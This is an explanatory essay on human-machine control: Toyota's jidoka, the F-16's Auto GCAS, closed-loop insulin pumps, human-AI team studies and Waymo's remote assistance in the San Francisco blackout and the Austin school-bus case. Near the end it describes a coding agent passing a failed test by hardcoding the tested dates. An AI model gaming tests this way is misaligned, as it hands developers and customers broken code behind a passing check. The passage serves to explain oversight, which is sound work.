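NUMMI is the most informative of these plants. General Motors closed its factory in Fremont, California, then reopened it in 1984 as NUMMI, a joint venture managed by Toyota, with many of the same workers. It soon matched Toyota's Takaoka plant on defects and came close on assembly hours per car, so differences between workers can't explain the gap between American and Japanese plants.

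But besides letting workers stop the line at Fremont, Toyota introduced a car that was easier to build, different suppliers, smaller stocks of parts, work teams and a promise to avoid layoffs. John Paul MacDuffie's 1995 study of 62 assembly plants found that such practices worked best together. No one has measured how much of the improvement came from jidoka alone. General Motors later tried Toyota's methods at its Van Nuys plant with much less success. Former employees told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 that managers there still cared most about keeping the line moving. That priority may have discouraged workers from pulling the cord to stop it.

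Jidoka also catches only problems that someone can detect during production. Toyota recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 because floor mats could trap the accelerator and some pedals could wear and stick, though nothing had looked wrong when workers fitted the parts.

### Why warnings failed fighter pilots

A diving aircraft can't stop and wait for a person to fix the problem, as a loom can. Fighter pilots sometimes black out in hard turns or lose their sense of which way is up, and then fly a working aircraft into the ground. Safety specialists call this controlled flight into terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, it accounts for 26 per cent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

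The Air Force first tried systems that warned pilots of impending collisions with the ground. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified needless warnings as the main limitation of these systems, since pilots soon learned to ignore the warnings. A warning also can't help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may respond by pulling the wrong way.

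The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, flies the escape maneuver itself. It is a form of runtime assurance, but unusually, the complex controller it guards against is a human. Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, lists the design priorities in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that endangered pilots or got in their way would be switched off.

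### Computing the last moment

The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if it began an escape now. According to Skoog, it predicts that the aircraft will carry on as before during a delay, then roll until its wings are level, pull up at 5g (five times the force of gravity) and climb away. The software accounts for the aircraft's weight, the load under its wings and the available thrust.

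It compares this path with a stored map of terrain heights. To save computing, it scans the ground the aircraft could cross, divides it into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band, which produces a simple outline of the ground ahead. The software adds allowances for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted path. When the path comes too close to the outline, the software takes control.

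A simplified example over flat ground shows how much the timing depends on the dive. Let the aircraft fly at 250 metres a second and take 1.5 seconds to react and roll level. Gravity cancels about one of the five g's in the pull, so the aircraft follows a curve with a radius of

speed² ÷ (4 × 9.81) = about 1,590 metres,

and the height it loses in the curve is the radius times (1 − the cosine of the dive angle).

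| | 30° dive | 60° dive |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of descent | 125 m/s | 217 m/s |
| Height lost before the pull | 188 m | 325 m |
| Height lost during the pull | 213 m | 796 m |
| Lowest height at which recovery can begin | 401 m | 1,121 m |

No fixed altitude would work for both dives. At 1,121 metres the system would take control from a pilot in the 30-degree dive who still had almost six seconds to spare, but waiting until 401 metres would be far too late for the steeper dive.

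A fixed safety margin has a similar problem. An extra 50 metres adds 0.4 seconds in the shallow dive but only 0.23 in the steep one. Skoog therefore measures the margin as available reaction time, the time between the start of a recovery and the moment recovery becomes impossible.

### The nuisance budget

A system that waits until the last moment must still leave room for its own errors. To find out how much room pilots would tolerate, the developers had them fly at terrain and pull up when they reached their limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that these flights defined a "nuisance budget", the interval in which the system has to act. It begins when an automatic recovery would no longer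 annoy the pilot and ends when even the hardest pull-up would only just clear the ground.

Waiting also makes an activation more likely to be genuine, whereas ordinary alarms are often false when failures are rare. If one pilot blacked out in 10,000 practice attacks, a warning five seconds before the last moment might sound in 1,000 of the dives, because attacking pilots routinely fly that close. Only one of those warnings would be genuine. By the last moment, almost every conscious pilot would have pulled up. If only one were late, the system would activate twice, once for that pilot and once for the unconscious one, so half of the activations would be genuine. A pilot's failure to pull up by then is good evidence of trouble, even without more data on the pilot's health.

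According to Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, a warning given late enough to avoid false alarms would come much too late for an F-16 pilot to understand the problem and recover, so the engineers had to persuade pilots to let the system take control, usually for a second or less. Pilots can still override the system or switch it off.

The developers tested in flight whether the system could prevent crashes without interfering with normal flying. An earlier test F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years, and Skoog credits the system with preventing the loss of that aircraft in 1995. Tests of the later version included dives of up to 90 degrees. They began with at least four seconds of available reaction time and worked down to 1.5, stopping sooner if the crew became uncomfortable. According to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance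 flight testing*, the later tests included more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. A Lockheed engineer on board the final flight saw the aircraft kick up dust from the desert floor without triggering the system.

The tuning does not automatically carry over to other aircraft. In tests of one version for light aircraft, more than 30 per cent of flights had unnecessary activations, especially around airports, where flying close to the ground is normal.

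### Thirteen pilots

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that within four months it had saved two pilots, the first during a steep strafing attack. Another pilot it saved was a foreign student training in Arizona, who passed out in a hard manoeuvre. The system rolled the wings level and began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness in time to pull harder.

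The published totals differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and the head of its Israeli subsidiary gave the same figures as minimums in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. A two-seat aircraft can explain why each total includes one more pilot than aircraft.

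These counts come from the system's developers and its manufacturer, but they are better evidence than most claims about accidents avoided. The system acts only when there is almost no time left for a successful pull-up, so a pilot who did nothing would have crashed, and one who woke a second or two later probably would have too. Investigators can check this from the recorded flight path. The other common figure, that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, is a design estimate based on past accidents, not a success rate measured in service.

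A machine also suits this job because saves are rare. The system has protected more than 600 F-16s and saved roughly one aircraft a year, so a person assigned to watch for such an emergency would almost never see one.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms was the biggest reason they trusted the system. The pilots also liked the escape manoeuvre, which they learn in training, and two arrowheads on the display that move towards each other as a collision approaches. The arrowheads work much like the gauge of remaining control that Norman's argument supports. But Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground than before, or come to rely on the system to save them. They did not measure whether either happens. Test pilots may also be more cautious than a squadron in combat training, and one of the co-authors,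 Skoog, managed the project.

Only aircraft that can carry Auto-GCAS benefit from it. In January 2026 an older Taiwanese F-16 disappeared on a night flight after the pilot reported a computer fault that hid his altitude and flight path. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that these aircraft have analogue flight controls and need extensive rewiring before the system can be installed. Reports from Taiwan suggest this work could last until 2028. Nobody can say yet whether the system would have saved the pilot, since a serious computer fault might have affected it too. The US Navy is about to start fitting the system to two of its own aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

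### An insulin pump that needs to know about dinner

An insulin pump for type 1 diabetes has to work all day and night, whereas Auto GCAS works for about a second at a time. People with this disease make almost no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use glucose. Too little insulin can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and too much can lower glucose enough to cause confusion, seizures or death.

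A hybrid closed-loop system has a sensor that measures glucose under the skin every five minutes, a pump, and a controller that adjusts the background (basal) flow of insulin. One common controller, Tandem's Control-IQ, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its standard setting, it reduces the flow if the prediction is below 112.5 milligrams per decilitre, stops it below 70 and increases it above 160. If the prediction exceeds 180, the pump can also give an extra dose, up to once an hour.

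The system is a hybrid because the wearer still has to enter the carbohydrate in each meal. Glucose from food can rise sharply within half an hour, but insulin injected under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, so a controller that waits for the rise responds too late. If it responds strongly, the insulin keeps working after the meal's effect has passed and glucose falls too low, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. The same overshoot limits how strongly a controller can correct the temperature of a slow-heating room. The wearer avoids the overshoot by telling the controller about the meal before the sensor can detect its effect.

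In 2019 Sue Brown and colleagues published a six-month randomised trial of Control-IQ in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 168 participants, aged 14 to 71, 112 used the closed loop and 56 used a sensor and pump without it. The trial measured the share of time that participants' glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

| Group | Before | During the six months |
|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | 61% | 71% |
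| Sensor and ordinary pump | 59% | 59% |

After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. People in the closed-loop group also spent slightly less time with low glucose, so the improvement did not come from just giving more insulin. Both groups had sensors and could see their readings, so the trial was a fair test of what automatic adjustment adds. It is much stronger evidence than Toyota's because people were randomly assigned to the groups.

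### Giving the wearer less to do

Later trials tested whether pumps could work with less input from the user. The "bionic pancreas" needs only the user's weight to start, and the user describes each meal as usual, larger or smaller instead of counting carbohydrate. In a 13-week trial published in 2022, 219 people used it and 107 continued their normal care. HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the previous months, fell from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent with the device and stayed at 7.7 per cent without it. Severe low glucose was more frequent with the device, at 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years against 10.8, but there were too few episodes to rule out chance.

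In 2023, Goran Petrovski and colleagues tested more directly how much careful counting helps. They gave 34 adolescents the same closed-loop pump for 12 weeks. Half counted carbohydrate precisely, and the others chose from a few preset meal sizes. Glucose was in the target range 80 per cent of the time for those who counted and about 73 per cent for those who used presets. Many families might accept that loss to do less arithmetic at every meal.

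Removing meal entries altogether sacrifices more glucose control. Charlotte Boughton and colleagues tried a fully automatic system for eight weeks with 26 adults who had type 1 diabetes and had struggled to control it. Participants spent 50 per cent of the time in range, compared with 36 per cent with an ordinary pump and a sensor. The improvement was larger than in Brown's trial, but it started from a much lower level and still left participants out of range half the time. A system that needs no meal entries may therefore suit people who often forget to make them, but a careful user would probably do worse with it.

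### When the sensor or the tube fails

The controller can't check the glucose reading it depends on or detect whether the tube is still in place. If the tube slips out of the skin, glucose rises and the controller increases the insulin dose, but none of it reaches the body. A blockage alarm may not sound, because the insulin is still flowing freely onto the skin. Pumps use only fast-acting insulin, so little remains in the body once delivery stops, and the wearer must notice the rising glucose, inject insulin by hand and replace the tube. The one case of ketoacidosis in Brown's trial happened in the closed-loop group, after this part of the pump failed.

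A false reading does harm whether it is too high or too low. Sleeping on a sensor can make it read too low, and the pump then cuts insulin when the body may need it. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could read too low for long periods. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths possibly linked to the fault. Many of those users did not have automatic pumps, but they too could have skipped insulin or eaten sugar because of a false low.

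Some failures start outside the control loop. In 2024 the FDA announced a recall of an iPhone app for Tandem's pumps. The app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. Tandem had received 224 reports of injury. A pump that loses contact with its sensor can return to a preset flow of insulin, but if its battery is flat, only the owner can take over.

The wearer has two advantages over the operator in Tempe. Glucose usually takes hours to reach a dangerous high, and the wearer can check a suspicious reading with a drop of blood and a separate meter. Low glucose is harder to manage because it can impair the judgement the wearer needs to treat it.

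### Why laboratory teams did worse

The gains of pump users and fighter pilots seem to conflict with the review that found that human–AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT published the review in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. They pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, which gave 370 results. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

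On average, people and AI working together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.54 where the AI was better than the person, but where the person was better, the combination outperformed the person by 0.46. Compared with people alone across all cases, the combinations performed 0.64 better on average.

In one experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the combination 90 per cent.

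Most of the experiments gave the person and the AI the same case and let the person make the final choice. That choice is hard to make well. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a person in 80, and their mistakes are independent. On average, their answers differ in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those. To do better than the AI alone, the person has to choose the right answer in more than 18 of the 26. Choosing by coin toss would lower the combined score to 85 on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain why the bird experts gained.

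This problem doesn't arise in any of the three older arrangements. An F-16 pilot does not have to decide, with the ground approaching, whether the software's prediction is more accurate than his own. The weaver does not also have to judge whether the thread has broken. A pump user and a controller both influence glucose, but the user supplies the one fact the controller lacks. Only three of the experiments in the review assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, so the review's average is weak evidence about such arrangements.

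The standards of comparison also differ. Brown's trial compared the combination with people using ordinary pumps, and the Air Force compares pilots who have Auto GCAS with pilots who don't. Vaccaro and colleagues also found a gain on that kind of comparison. The stricter comparison, which includes the machine working alone, makes no sense for Auto GCAS, because it can't fly a mission. It is more useful for insulin, where the trials by Petrovski and Boughton suggest that the machine does worse when the person contributes less, though the two trials involved different people and different pumps.

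Jidoka, Auto GCAS and insulin pumps are also a biased sample. They are well known because they worked, and engineers spent decades refining them. The review included whatever researchers had tried, often with volunteers who were new to the AI. A fair sample of real combinations would have to include failures such as Uber's test car in Tempe.

A large Swedish trial of breast screening gives better evidence that the division of labour matters, because combinations did badly in the review on decisions like reading a scan. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, led by Kristina Lång, a program first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the program's marks to help them. In results published in 2025 for about 106,000 women, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without it. The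 radiologists also had 44 per cent fewer readings to do. The trial didn't test the program alone, so it can't show whether the combination would have done better than that.

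## What happened when robotaxis asked people for help

Radiologists in the Swedish trial still read every scan, but robotaxi companies let the car handle most situations alone and bring in a person only when its software requests help. The best known is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its driverless cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week by February 2026.

Answering questions is easier than the Tempe operator's job of staying alert in a car that seldom needed help. The arrangement also resembles jidoka, but a stopped taxi, unlike a stopped loom, may be blocking an ambulance.

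### From a question to an answer

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the staff who help Aurora's driverless trucks to dispatchers who advise human drivers. The staff supply information, and the truck acts on it only if it can do so safely. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a similar arrangement in more detail.

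Suppose a Waymo car comes to a row of traffic cones and its software can't tell whether the lane ahead is closed. The car sends a question to an assistance centre, where the system assigns it to a free agent with the right training. Meanwhile, the car stays in control of its driving and keeps working on the problem. Waymo says cars resolve the "vast majority" of their questions before an agent answers. Otherwise the agent replies or suggests a path, on average within seconds, and then waits for a question from another car.

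The car checks the advice against its sensor data and can reject it or delay acting on it. Waymo gives the example of a car that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. If the car loses its connection to the centre, it should look for a safe place to pull over as its fallback. Aurora's trucks should do the same if nobody answers.

Waymo's cars also ask for help in some situations they could confidently handle alone. The company treats this as an extra layer of safety.

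The companies call all this advice. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes the label in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that somebody who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. The agent doesn't steer, but the answer can determine whether the car crosses the junction.

### Advice or remote driving

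Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, gives its remote staff more power. They can advise a car, change its path or nudge it a short distance. As a last resort, they can drive it themselves. Tesla told Markey in a letter that they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay between vehicle and staff |
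|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No | About 150 milliseconds to US centres, 250 to centres abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Tesla allows remote driving so that it can move a stranded car without waiting for somebody to reach it. But the remote driver sees the road slightly late, and Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels about 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph, so Tesla's speed limit removes much of the danger.

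Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Seventy agents and three thousand cars

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

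The number of agents limits how much help the cars can receive. If every car were on the road and every agent worked without a break, each car would get about 1.4 minutes of attention an hour. That is too little for people to be secretly driving the fleet, but it doesn't show whether a car needs help several times an hour or once a day.

Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked the companies for that number, and all seven refused to give it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (March 2026). Waymo considers its rate a trade secret. It also argues that the raw number of requests reveals little about the cars' performance, since the cars resolve most questions themselves. It says that requests per mile have fallen over time. Both points may be right, but outsiders can't check whether the rate has fallen.

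Markey's office also criticised the differences in delay between companies. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional, and no federal standard sets a limit. The office considers Waymo's longer delay to agents in the Philippines a safety risk. That objection would be serious if the agents drove the cars, but they give advice that already takes seconds to arrive, so an extra tenth of a second matters much less than having an agent free to answer.

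### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns to cross, but the cars sometimes request confirmation from a human agent before they go.

Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. But the outage also caused a spike in requests for confirmation, which led to a backlog, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. One resident told Fortune that five of them were crowding the junction outside his apartment.

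SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reconstructs the effect on the emergency services from the city's records. Combined with what Waymo told the state regulator, they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reached the substation and met a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to let other crews in. |
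| About 3 pm | Emergency dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. |
| About 5 pm | Cars' requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance set out towards 7th Street. A stalled Waymo car blocked its way, and it arrived 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher called about a car that was keeping a fire crew from a burning building, and was still on hold ten minutes later. |
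| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its service. |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city received more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline staff were therefore overloaded too, so the city could not easily tell them which cars most urgently needed to move.

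Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car being unable to proceed without outside help, an average of about two per car. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), wrongly reported the stops as more than 1,500 separate cars.

Waymo told the regulator that the car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of the stops. After the rest, somebody had to retrieve it. A spokesperson told KQED that the company's own crews and tow trucks had moved 62 cars and first responders had moved two, but the city counted at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

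The city warns that it cannot tell from its records how much of the harm was caused by the cars rather than the blackout. Emergency calls were about 40 per cent above average that day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars. But the city identified 42 incidents involving the cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before, and thinks many more went unreported because staff were busy.

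A shortage of agents may not explain every stop. By Waymo's account, the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests rose sharply. Still, Koopman told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

### How a backlog starts

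Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help or how long agents spend on each answer. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 3,000 cars and 70 agents.

Suppose each car sends one question every two hours on an ordinary evening, which adds up to 25 questions a minute across the fleet. If each answer takes an agent one minute, 25 agents are busy on average. As long as the questions arise independently, the number of busy agents will rarely rise above 40, so 70 agents seem like plenty.

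Then a blackout hits the area where 600 of the cars are driving, and each of those begins to ask five questions an hour.

| Situation | Questions per minute | Time per answer | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 25 | 1 minute | 25 |
| Blackout, 600 cars affected | 50 from those cars, 20 from the rest | 1 minute | 70 |
| Blackout, with harder questions | 50 from those cars, 20 from the rest | 90 seconds for the affected cars, 1 minute for the rest | 95 |

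In the second row, all 70 agents are busy, so even a short burst of questions starts a queue. In the third row, agents need longer to judge each crowded, unlit junction. Each minute, 95 minutes of work arrive and the agents can do only 70, so the backlog grows by 25 minutes of work.

The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new questions. If agents answer questions in the order they arrive, the queue levels off at about 300 cars, and each answer takes nearly six minutes longer. More than a third of those cars are outside the blackout area, where the traffic lights still work.

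The company could end this backlog by finding 25 more agents at short notice. It could also take the affected cars off the road, as Waymo eventually did, or reduce the number of requests for help. If the 600 cars sent half as many requests, the work would fall to what 57.5 agents can handle and the queue would clear.

In the example, any of the 70 agents can take any request, but Waymo certifies agents for particular tasks, so a real queue could form sooner. Cars that resolve their own questions would shorten the queue.

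In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. He pointed out that agents may then need to free the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. He also suspected that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests, which he had seen elsewhere in the industry, could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

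Waymo could share 70 agents among 3,000 cars because the cars normally request help at different times. In a blackout, hundreds of cars request help about the same problem at once, so the number of agents needed depends much more on the busiest hour than on the average one.

### Letting the cars decide more

Waymo responded mainly by reducing its cars' requests for confirmation. It had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller, and decided they no longer suited the fleet's size. It began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively".

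The change makes some sense, because a car with data showing that the whole district has lost power has less need to confirm that a signal is really dark. But the checks presumably caught some mistakes, and Waymo has not disclosed how often an agent's answer changes what a car does. The change loses very little if agents almost always approved the car's plan, but it could cause accidents if they corrected the plan once in every few hundred junctions.

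The information about power cuts also doesn't help with other emergencies. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Smith noted that if wireless networks fail, no agent can help, however many are on duty. Cummings, now at George Mason University, told Reuters that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

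San Francisco asked the state to make companies write emergency plans and rehearse them with the city. The city had trouble with the hotline during an earlier emergency, in June 2025. Dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. Since July 2026, a California law has required operators of driverless cars to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

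Engineers grade automated vehicles by how much they depend on people. At level 4, which Waymo claims, the car must reach a safe condition without human help. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, as no human driver would, may belong at level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over. The difference hardly matters on a quiet street, but in San Francisco the stopped cars blocked the ambulance.

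### A school bus in Austin

The cars in San Francisco waited too long for answers, but a car in Austin got a wrong one on the morning of 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the federal accident investigators' preliminary account.

A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

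The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

The car's first action was correct, and it would have obeyed the law if a person's mistake had not set it moving. Markey's office says the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. The office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection played a part. The agent's location makes it less likely that they lacked a US licence, since the staff with foreign licences are in the Philippines. The investigators have not yet said why the agent answered "No".

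A car's ability to reject advice works best when the car has its own evidence against the advice, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. In this case, the car had requested help with a fact it could not determine with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer unless its designers had programmed it to give flashing lights priority over an agent.

A wrong "No" could have killed a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting for perhaps another minute. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, much as the EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm a face match. But that would double the work on those questions, and two agents looking at the same unclear picture might make the same mistake.

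Working conditions may also matter. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time. Measuring speed makes sense when cars are waiting in traffic, but it could encourage agents to answer before they have looked properly. There is no evidence yet that this happened in Austin.

### The recall and what came after

By then, Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months, and the earlier cases had a different cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped, then passed close to children who were getting off.

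NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company had programmed its cars to keep out of the way of buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the way.

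Waymo's engineers found the fault in October. They updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, and in December the company filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations caused by the fault and no collisions. The quick repair supports one argument for self-correcting machines, that a software improvement can reach every machine of the same type, although the fault had spread the same way.

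The update did not end the violations. The Austin school district reported a 20th citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and said the company refused. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the update had made the cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. The case on East Oltorf Street came the following month. If the agent's answer caused it, no change to how the software weighs blocking a bus could have prevented it.

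In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

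That would be an improvement, but part of the period was the summer holiday, when few school buses run. A citation also requires a camera or a witness, so there may have been more violations than citations. The regulator still has to determine what caused the incidents after the update and how many involved a wrong answer from an agent.

Remote assistance can't help when a car mistakes an unusual situation for an ordinary one and doesn't ask for help. The cars in another 2026 recall may not have asked for this reason. NHTSA reported that the software in 3,871 Waymo systems could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted its freeway driving while it worked on a fix.

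### What the crash figures cover

Waymo defends the arrangement by citing its crash record. It reported in its letter to Markey that, over 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It gave KQED a figure of 88 per cent for San Francisco alone.

NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that outside analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The two analyses may not be fully independent, since the newsletter's founder, Timothy B. Lee, has also written about Waymo's crashes for Ars Technica. A 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles, but Waymo employees were among its authors.

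Futurism notes that critics say the data are selective. The comparison also depends on an estimate of how often human drivers would crash on the same streets. But even if Waymo had overestimated the human rate by a factor of two, its cars would still have 80 per cent fewer serious crashes. Evidence about deaths is much more limited, because American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average driving would produce only one or two in 127 million.

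The crash figures also leave out most of what went wrong in San Francisco and Austin. They don't include a car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes or one that passes a school bus without hitting a child. A company can have an excellent crash record and still create a serious problem for a city in an emergency. That problem may grow with the fleet, which had spread to 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

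The figures also don't measure how much the agents contribute, because they cover the cars and the agents together. Agents do not prevent sudden collisions, which the car has to avoid by itself. They may prevent slower mistakes, such as driving into a flooded street, but they caused at least one mistake in Austin. Waymo logs every exchange between a car and an agent, so it could count the mistakes agents prevented and the mistakes they caused, but it has kept the results confidential.

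## AI agents that correct themselves and people who approve their work

Unlike Waymo's remote agents, who are people, an AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search files, run commands and change things. It works in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. Programming suits this loop well because code gives quick feedback. A program runs or stops with an error message, and a test passes or fails.

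### One failed test and two ways to pass it

Suppose a developer asks an agent to write the part of a hotel's booking system that counts the nights in a stay. The agent's first version assumes that February always has 28 days. When the agent runs the tests, one fails with a message showing that the code counted 1 night instead of 2 for a stay from 28 February to 1 March 2028. The agent reads the message, finds the assumption in its code and replaces it with a standard calendar function that handles leap years. It runs the tests again and they all pass.

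This is closed-loop control, with the failed test as the measured error. The agent has much more freedom than the F-15's adaptive controller, because it can rewrite the whole function instead of adjusting a few numbers. The failed test also gave it new information. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models that were only told to reconsider their answers sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones.

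But the agent could also have added a line that returns 2 for those exact dates. The test would still pass, and the hotel would undercharge its guests in 2032. An agent that aims only to pass the tests has no reason to prefer the better repair. A developer who read the code would see the difference at once. A second test with a date in 2032 would also reveal it, as long as the agent could not see that test and write a special line for it.

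Even honest mistakes add up over a long task. Li and colleagues treat one cycle of editing, testing and retrying as a unit of work. If each unit has a probability p of being correct, given that the earlier ones were, then the chance that L units in a row are all correct is p^L. With an illustrative p of 0.95, that chance is 51 per cent for 13 units and 49 per cent for 14. Someone who wanted a 90 per cent chance would need an outside check after every 2 units. A real agent's p would depend on the task.

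### Eleven hours, or more than 270

Hidden tests are a common way to check whether an agent has solved a problem. They caused trouble in June 2026, when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need.

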